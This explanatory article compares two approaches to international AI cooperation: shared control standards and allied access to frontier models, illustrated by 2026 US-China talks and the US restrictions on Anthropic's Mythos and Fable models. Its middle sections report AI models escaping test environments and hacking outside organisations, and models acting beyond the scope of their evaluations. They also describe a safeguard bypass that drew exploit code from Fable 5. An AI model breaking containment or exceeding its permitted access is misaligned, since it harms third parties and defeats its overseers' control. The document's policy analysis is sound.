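# International cooperation on AI: shared control standards or access to frontier models

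## What control standards and model access are, and which governments discuss them

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by governments to agree on how companies and states build, test and use AI models. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A government that drafts the agenda for talks about frontier models has to choose between proposing control standards and proposing model access. Control standards are shared rules or methods for testing, securing, containing and overseeing AI models, and for reporting failures. Model access is permission and practical ability to use, test or hold a model.

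Governments discussed both control standards and model access in 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported in May that US and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing best practices to keep hostile non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. A month later, at the summit of the Group of Seven (G7) industrialised democracies in France, delegates asked US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether a few "trusted partners" could be exempted from a US ban on foreign use of the newest models from the American developer Anthropic, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The two aims are separate, since the Beijing talks could succeed without giving China access to American models, and the G7 proposal could succeed without an agreement on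 how to test them.

### The parts of a control standard

A dialogue can cover only part of a full control standard. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that, for the November 2026 meeting between the US and China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed testing before release, keeping human judgment in command, and direct alerts about serious incidents. A full standard would include more than these.

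In a dangerous-capability test, a developer or a government laboratory gives a model tasks that would be useful to an attacker and records how far it gets. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose assessing these risks before release: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors, such as defective code, that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Their proposal also includes red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get around a model's safeguards.

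Agreeing on the list is easier than agreeing on how to test models, because scores depend on the set-up. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, developers concede that many of their evaluations are harmless stand-ins for real tasks, and that results shift with the scaffolding, the software that lets a model call tools and work through many steps. Anthropic says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets using a commercially available model and custom scaffolding. Two governments testing the same model could report quite different dangers if only one of them used scaffolding like that.

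A release threshold sets a score above which the developer withholds the model, restricts who may use it, or adds safeguards before release. The United States has something that resembles a threshold. An executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Because the process is classified, other governments cannot adopt it as a shared standard in its current form. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep release restrictions out of US-China talks until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

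A weight-security standard would specify how developers must protect a model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, from thieves and insiders. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge and remove its safeguards. The standard would do nothing about open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. This is a large exception, since almost all of China's models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. They call the security of such models an unsolved technical problem.

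Containment applies mostly to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Containing an agent means limiting the networks, accounts and machines it can reach. A United Nations (UN) scientific panel reported in July 2026 that agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Failures can also happen during testing. Tanner and colleagues summarise a policy discussion later that month in which one participant said that OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had caused a recent breach of internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

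Leaders have found it easiest to discuss human authority over consequential decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed more broadly that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither statement is much of a standard yet. "Involved", for example, could describe an officer who weighs the evidence for an hour or one who approves a target every few seconds.

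Incident notification is a duty or channel for warning other governments of a serious AI failure or misuse. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on it. The White House text refers to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". This difference in wording is trivial, but the channel will work only if both governments agree on which events to report. Even within the United States, New York and California have had to coordinate their definitions so that each state can interpret the other's reports.

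### The access ladder

Model access comes in degrees, listed below roughly from most to least dependent on the developer and its home government.

1. Ordinary use through an interface. The model runs on the developer's computers and the user sends it requests over the internet. The developer can filter the requests or close the account.
2. Vetted use of a restricted model. Approved organisations use, on set conditions, a model that the developer keeps from the general public.
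3. Evaluator access. A government body or independent tester examines the model in order to assess it, and not to benefit from using it.
4. Possession of the weights. The holder runs the model on its own machines and can modify it.
5. The computing power to train a model of one's own, together with the staff and data that training requires.

The important distinction is between evaluator access and possession, because someone else can withdraw any access short of possession. In June 2026, a US order cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government that has already downloaded an open-weight model cannot lose that copy in this way, though the copy may be older or weaker than the model the government lost access to.

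Very few countries can reach the highest level of access. The UN panel estimated that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries combined. The panel also attributed the divide between countries to their capacity to influence how AI develops, in which it included infrastructure, talent and competent public bodies. On this view, a government could subscribe to every model on the market and still have little say in what developers build next.

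"Trusted partner" has been used in two ways in this debate. In the G7 discussions, trusted partners could be countries or companies, and the purpose was to exempt them from a ban on foreigners, according to a diplomat who spoke to Rose and colleagues. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that ten days later the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". These were more than 100 companies and institutions, which The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) identifies as American. For a foreign government, these two uses are nearly opposite. In diplomacy, trusted-partner access means the use of a restricted model by approved states or organisations that accept set conditions.

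### What each would give a foreign government

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

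If a government outside Glasswing is worried about its banks, cooperation on control standards would give it a method for measuring how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. It could apply this method to models built or sold at home. It might also learn how Anthropic guards the model's weights. If someone stole the model or used it to attack a payment system, the government might receive a warning through a notification channel in time to act. Even without an agreement, it would benefit from repairs that Glasswing members make to widely used software, once the suppliers publish the updates. But a bank's own code, which nobody else runs, would stay unexamined.

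With access, the banks could use the model to find flaws in their own systems and patch them before an attacker found them. In mid-June no European bank could do this, although cybersecurity experts believed that Mythos might greatly strengthen attacks on banks. Access would give the government no assurance about how other developers test their models or what other users do with this one. It would also create a risk for everyone else, because a government that can search its own banks' code for flaws can often search a neighbour's, and finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing software and breaking into it. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions might find the latest US models useful for defence, but still want the subject kept out of the US-China talks. They quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls it "politically radioactive" in Washington.

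### Why evaluator access falls between the two

A government that wants to know whether a developer has met a testing standard can read the developer's results or test the model itself. Testing the model tells it more but requires access. Evaluator access is therefore a form of model access that serves a control standard, but checking the standard is hard to separate from using the model's capabilities. To assess a model like Mythos properly, testers have to let it search for flaws in realistic software, preferably with the safeguards off. They learn how dangerous the model is, and they may also end up with a list of the flaws it found. If the testers work for a state that conducts cyber operations, outsiders cannot easily find out who sees the list.

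The United States has a clear example of evaluator access in the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its counterpart to other countries' AI security or safety institutes. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, having reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The June executive order is a less clear case. It invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days with a model before release, an arrangement RUSI calls a "preview before the preview". Tanner and colleagues point out that the order states no evaluative purpose for those days beyond identifying which models it covers. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in the lead. Because the National Security Agency gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government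 systems, an ally could reasonably wonder whether the 30 days are for inspecting the model or for using it before others can.

The AI Office of the European Union (EU) can demand information and run evaluations under powers set out in published law, which addresses the complaint about secrecy. But the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and developers hesitate to open their models to an office that also regulates them. RUSI's research suggests that as models grow more sophisticated, evaluators will need more access to find weaknesses such as jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safeguards), so the level of access considered "appropriate" will probably keep rising. In June 2026 the EU was seeking access to Mythos to study its implications. A US official considering that request would have had to judge how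 far studying the model differs from using it.

### Where governments discuss them

Five forums carry most of this discussion, and their memberships overlap less than one might expect.

| Forum | Members | Main emphasis | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-China dialogue | The United States and China | Control standards: exchange of views on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* |
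| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part | Child safety in the 2026 declarations; supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure in discussion | Tanner and colleagues |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Both: opportunities, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, human rights and oversight | Tanner and colleagues |
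| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Safety institutes and similar government offices from a range of countries, without China | Control standards: research and shared testing methods | MacCarthy and Schonander |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed by China) | 29 signatories by July 2026, none of them Western | Access and capacity: help for countries that want to build their own capability | Tanner and colleagues |

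The United States and China meet in only two of these forums, their own dialogue and the UN's. The UN dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

Official agendas also understate how much governments care about access. At the G7, delegates raised the trusted-partner idea on the sidelines of a dinner, and no statement on it was due. The UN's consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, are a better measure. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building overlaps with benefit sharing, meaning arrangements that give countries without frontier developers a share of the technology or its gains.

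There are four positions on the choice. Supporters of standards alone, such as MacCarthy and Schonander, want experts to exchange methods for testing and securing models without discussing access, an approach close to what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "AI safety in parallel". Those who put access first worry about losing a model that hospitals, banks or ministries depend on. They can cite the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", as reported by Chan (2026) in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Advocates of an exchange would give governments access to restricted models if they accept safety commitments, and withdraw it if they break them. Others would rely on neither standards nor access, either because they expect Beijing to give up very little in direct talks, a view that ChinaTalk's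 *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* attributes to American hawks, or because they would rather build their own models than ask for someone else's. Canada combines the second and fourth positions, since in the same month as Carney's remark it announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

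## The case for talks on control standards alone

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, argue for modest US-China talks on AI. Under their plan, officials and engineers who know how to test and secure models would meet often to share what they had learned, without making any commitments. The talks would not cover Chinese access to US models, US export controls on AI chips, or China's policy of publishing its models' weights. They also would not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

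Supporters of talks on control standards alone want a narrow agenda because they expect a broader one to achieve less. Their case depends on three premises: AI accidents and misuse cross borders, each country benefits from the other's safety regardless of what the other does in return, and access to frontier models is too contested to discuss.

### Why help a rival with safety?

Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund, recounts that a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and, in July 2026, Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. Labs in both the United States and China have therefore lost control of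 a model, and a model that escapes a test in one country can attack computers in another. Welch does not describe a Chinese model damaging an American target, or the reverse, so these incidents are better evidence that such cross-border accidents could happen than that they have. The evidence on misuse is more direct. AsiaOne reported that Bessent complained in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks.

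Governments also worry about much the same things. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, names four shared fears: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The essay's better evidence is that countries have started to act on these fears without a treaty. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release, and Trump's June order creates a voluntary pre-release process in the United States. South Korea and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations. That threshold will need regular review because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less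 computation. MacCarthy and Schonander's list of risks leaves out mass manipulation, which Washington and Beijing would struggle to treat as a purely technical problem.

The premise about incentives is less familiar. Suppose Chinese engineers learn from Americans a better way to keep an agent inside its test environment. American networks are then a little safer, even if China gives nothing back. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to hand over the method, and China has the same reason to hand over its own. (This assumes that the method does not also help the rival build stronger models, which is a separate dispute.)

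Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes this kind of cooperation as "parallel". Each government adopts tests, safety protocols or limits on development without requiring the other to do the same. In an arms control treaty, by contrast, each party scraps missiles because the other does, so each needs to know whether the other is cheating, and proof of cheating releases it from the bargain. Under parallel action, an American lab that learns of lax testing in China still has reason to keep testing, because the tests protect Americans from the lab's own models. The talks can therefore begin before anyone has worked out how to carry out inspections.

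An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this reasoning. Suppose, in arbitrary units of money, that a round of pre-release tests costs a country 2 and prevents damage worth 3 at home and 3 abroad. Each country will run the tests whatever the other does, because 3 is more than 2. Suppose each country could also hold back its strongest model for six months, at a cost of 10, and prevent damage worth 6 at home and 6 abroad. Neither will do this alone, since it would pay 10 to save itself 6. But if both hold back, each pays 10 and avoids damage worth 12. Parallel action would therefore produce the tests but not the delay, even though both countries would be better off if both delayed.

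Talks can still make a safety measure worth taking alone when it otherwise would not be. A shared method makes a test cheaper, and a frank account of an accident may persuade a government that it has underestimated the danger at home. Whether parallel action is enough therefore depends on how many of the important safety measures are worth taking alone. Securing model weights probably is, since no developer wants its model stolen, but slowing down in the middle of a race probably is not.

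Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, puts the case more bluntly. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as saying that dialogue is how Washington gets "visibility" into where China is going with AI. She added that if the United States were shut out of China's work, it could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a sceptic in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and a Chinese delegation that took it seriously would say very little.

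### What stays off the table, and why

When MacCarthy and Schonander wrote, the US government was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved American users. An American delegation that put access on the agenda would have been offering something its own government was withholding from US allies.

Their reasoning on chips is similar. Members of Congress want tighter limits on what companies may sell to China and on who may use US technology in data centres in third countries. If the AI talks could affect those limits, every supporter of export controls would have a reason to oppose the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants stronger controls, accepts that tightening them would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", as long as the talks exclude export controls. Events in November 2026 partly support this. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department further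 restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Three days later, Trump and Xi still discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute continued.

The separation also limits what the United States can seek. MacCarthy and Schonander say that US negotiators should not use safety talks to hold back China's capabilities or to make Chinese developers stop publishing weights, because Beijing would see this as an indirect attempt at containment. Chinese commentators voiced a similar suspicion before the September talks began. According to Asia Times (2026), they said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI regardless. Besides, the United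 States does not restrict open-weight models at home, and its 2025 AI Action Plan praised their "geostrategic value".

But this exclusion fits poorly with the purpose of the talks, which Bessent said in May was to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The easiest way for a criminal group to get a capable model is to download an open-weight one, and if the two sides cannot discuss whether to publish weights, they give up their most direct means of preventing that. MacCarthy and Schonander would instead have them work together on the unsolved problem of safeguarding open models. Their caution still has some merit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that closed American models were no use to his team during the July attack because their safeguards blocked the team's requests. He said the team defended the company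 with an open Chinese model instead (reported in Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

### How much to ask for

People who want the talks to focus on safety differ on how binding they should be. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a modest arrangement, an exchange of methods. They take their two topics, a shared understanding of risk and best practices for reducing it, from the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer. Each side would explain how it tests and confines models and what it does to make them behave as their users intend. Each might also agree to contact the other between meetings about urgent matters. Over several years, the arrangement could grow into what the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development calls a trans-governmental network, in which specialist regulators from many countries know one another and talk routinely.

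Industry analyst Paul Triolo would go further and have the two governments agree on red lines and on what to do in a crisis. Their agreement would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by non-state actors. Unlike a best practice, a red line can be broken, so each side needs a way to detect the other's violations and some idea of how to respond. Dario Amodei proposed a similar plan to the Security Council in September. He would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave both red lines and release restrictions for later.

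McGuire wants limits on development itself. He would seek agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes a similar position. Pacing the frontier means slowing the development of the strongest models so that safety research can catch up, as the six-month delay does in the invented example. Neither country will choose that delay alone, so parallel action cannot produce it, and McGuire's proposal requires negotiation and, eventually, verification.

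McGuire asks the most of Beijing but still wants to keep export controls out of the talks. Negotiators can therefore decide what the talks cover separately from how binding the commitments are. Someone who thinks the Brookings plan is too timid could ask for firmer safety commitments without adding chips or model access to the agenda.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials first held dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander treat the mismatch between the delegations as a staffing mistake that better preparation could fix. But Beijing may have chosen its delegation because it wanted to talk about trade, in which case matching the delegations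 better would not have helped much.

The next opening came with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but both governments said little about it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year and the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef, but does not mention AI. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's readout mentioned technology competition. The evidence of an agreement came from Bessent, who spoke of a "protocol", and from a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, who confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

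The talks took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The two sides were better matched than in Geneva, but these were trade negotiators. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names no technical official on either side, although some may have attended. Despite its headline, the article has only one sentence about AI, at the end. China's commerce ministry nevertheless counted the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which is correct only if Geneva is excluded. MacCarthy and Schonander had hoped for regular meetings between specialists, separate from trade talks, but the New York meeting covered both AI and tariffs.

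Four days later, on the morning of his Washington summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two governments then set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs overall. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, quickly set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander could accept that limit, since they want any wider forum to stay "rigidly non-regulatory".

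Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table compares what each side put on record about AI after their 2026 meetings.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Nothing in the fact sheet; Bessent speaks of a "protocol" on best practices | Nothing in the readout; a spokesman confirms an "intergovernmental dialogue" |
| New York, 20 September | Bessent proposes that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security | "Dialogues on AI-related issues" |
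| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026"; a channel for SI incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026"; a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi calls for both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control; nothing on military AI |

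The White House's September text, as Stan quotes it, matches the one in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, almost clause for clause, so officials evidently worked on the wording together. But the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", and the ministry's text contains no such agreement. The pledge on military AI, which matters much more, also appears in only one party's account. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang's (2026) Xinhua report from Shenzhen, does not mention it.

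It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the United States had established the dialogue and was still setting up the channel. Yang and Wang mention no session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. In his remarks after the meeting, Bessent reported a result on only one of the items he had put on the November agenda, human judgment in command. Neither he nor Xinhua mentioned testing before release, which comes closest to what MacCarthy and Schonander want.

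### Are declarations worth having?

Impatient critics say that the talks produce little more than declarations. They usually cite the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two leaders did not define human control, and neither offered the other a way to check it.

MacCarthy and Schonander concede most of this and recommend the statement as a model anyway. In their account, each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, whatever the other did, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. Because the two governments acted in parallel, the statement may have changed nothing in either country's command system, but it could still have been useful. A government that expects its rival to automate nuclear launch has a reason to automate its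 own, for fear of being too slow. A public commitment from the rival's leader weakens that reason to the extent that the government believes it. Officials who oppose automation in their own country can also cite their president's commitment.

But nuclear launch is an easy case because few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. Biden and Xi gave up almost nothing, so their promise is weak evidence that they or their successors would give up something they value. A general rule for military AI would require a greater sacrifice, because a weapon that waits for a human may lose to one that does not. Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding in much the same terms as the 2024 statement, saying that it had "nothing to do with competition". He has described it both as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" and as applying to "major" military operations. A drone that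 picks its own target in the middle of a battle would break the first rule but might well comply with the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Exchanging methods should achieve more than this without harder bargaining. If American testers gave their Chinese counterparts a procedure for checking whether an agent can break out of its test environment, a laboratory in Shanghai could run it the next day, and no one would have to trust anyone else's declaration. The September agreement doesn't provide for any such exchange.

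## The case for putting access first

Some governments put access first because a shared test of Anthropic's Mythos model would not let their banks use it. They want talks to settle who may use the strongest models, and how secure that use is, before turning to common safety rules. Some of them want a particular American model this year, while others want computers, engineers and a say in what developers build.

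### Defenders and attackers

Anthropic itself gave much of the argument for access in its April announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to reach the same capability soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first.

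Early access gives defenders time. In a hypothetical case, a bank needs six months to search and repair its own code with a frontier model, and attackers will have a comparable model in eight. If the bank gets access today, it finishes two months before the attackers start, but if it has to wait until they have their model, it is exposed for six months. Even if the attackers needed only four months, early access would cut the bank's exposure from six months to two.

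Attack capability has been rising fast enough to make this a practical concern. According to a University of Surrey press release, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had made almost no progress on it. A simulated network is an easier target than one whose owners are watching, so these results are better evidence that capability is rising than of how much danger real networks face.

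Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, made the same case before the NATO summit in Ankara in July, arguing that allies can have any capability their adversaries have if they move first (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). EU institutions had openly demanded Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate it. All eleven partners that Anthropic named in April are based in the United States. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

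Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds an argument from American self-interest. A financial crash that starts with a cyberattack abroad would reach the United States, and Washington would handle it worse if it had denied allied defenders and safety institutes the evidence beforehand. This is a good reason to share findings, though a somewhat weaker one to share the model.

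RUSI qualifies the whole argument by warning that attention to the frontier can crowd out basic security, such as proper authentication, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. If an attacker can enter a hospital's network with a clerk's stolen password, a model that finds obscure flaws in the hospital's code won't help much. Access to Mythos is worth most to organisations that already have basic security in place, which many public bodies don't.

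### How foreign users lost the newest models, and what they got back

Anthropic was choosing who could have access to its Mythos model before Washington intervened. It turned down a Chinese think tank that had asked for access at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, says the exchange alarmed the White House National Security Council. US officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

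Access for allies was widening at the time. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Some accounts give 150 as the total, but that figure covers only the new organisations. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats a Financial Times list of countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight in Europe. The list also includes NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. IDM notes that Anthropic declined to confirm the countries.

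The table follows access abroad to each new model from then on.

| Date (2026) | Change | Access outside the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 for the general public; Mythos 5 only for a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both models | None to either model |
| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions | None to either model |
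| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both models | Fable 5 from 1 July; Mythos 5 still under discussion |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | Approved Glasswing partners |
| 6 October | Anthropic moves Glasswing members into a verification programme | Organisations and individuals can apply |
| November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order of 12 June gave no details of the security concern and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

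Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but others with access to those models could check this claim.

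A ban by nationality was an odd response to such a flaw, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards works as well in the United States as in Britain. The ban fits better with another worry. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the Trump administration feared military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. But the ban also covered British hospitals, which was not necessary to address that worry.

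Britain spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the EU lobbied too. In a New York Post report, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), an administration official called an exemption for any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical". At the G7 summit that week, Emmanuel Macron met Amodei separately, and delegates floated the "trusted partners" idea. According to RUSI, the leaders' meeting with Trump and the AI companies did not cover the order.

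On 26 June, the day selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to the South China Morning Post. Foreign customers of either company therefore had reason to worry about access, whatever they thought of Anthropic's quarrels with the administration.

Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick conditionally lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

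Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but this did little for foreign defenders. Its safeguards block many requests defenders would want to make, such as to find vulnerabilities, and the fix for the Amazon technique made them block more harmless requests. Glasswing's international partners needed Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then, Anthropic had released its successor. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that ENISA did not have the newer model and that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received it before release.

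Access is now easier to apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The lowest tier covers ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days. The rules don't list eligible or excluded countries. The top tier is meant for teams that need to run high-risk test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. A commercial bank in Madrid that needs access for ordinary defensive work can therefore hope for a quick answer, but a foreign central bank that wants to run high-risk tests on its settlement system also has to satisfy the US government.

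Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview in April.

### Dependence on a supplier

The June order also prompted an argument about dependence, which has little to do with cyberattacks. If a ministry runs a service on an American model, the US government can stop that service, even if the model is safe and the two countries are friendly. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" where critical infrastructure depends on one provider. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, pointed to defence, where the most capable models now run in drones and counter-drone systems.

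The harm in June was probably small. The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. But Anthropic had released the model on a Tuesday and withdrew it that Friday, so users had little time to come to depend on it, and the company's older models kept running. The episode is good evidence that Washington will cut allies off without notice, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a cut-off could do, because an order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would be far more serious.

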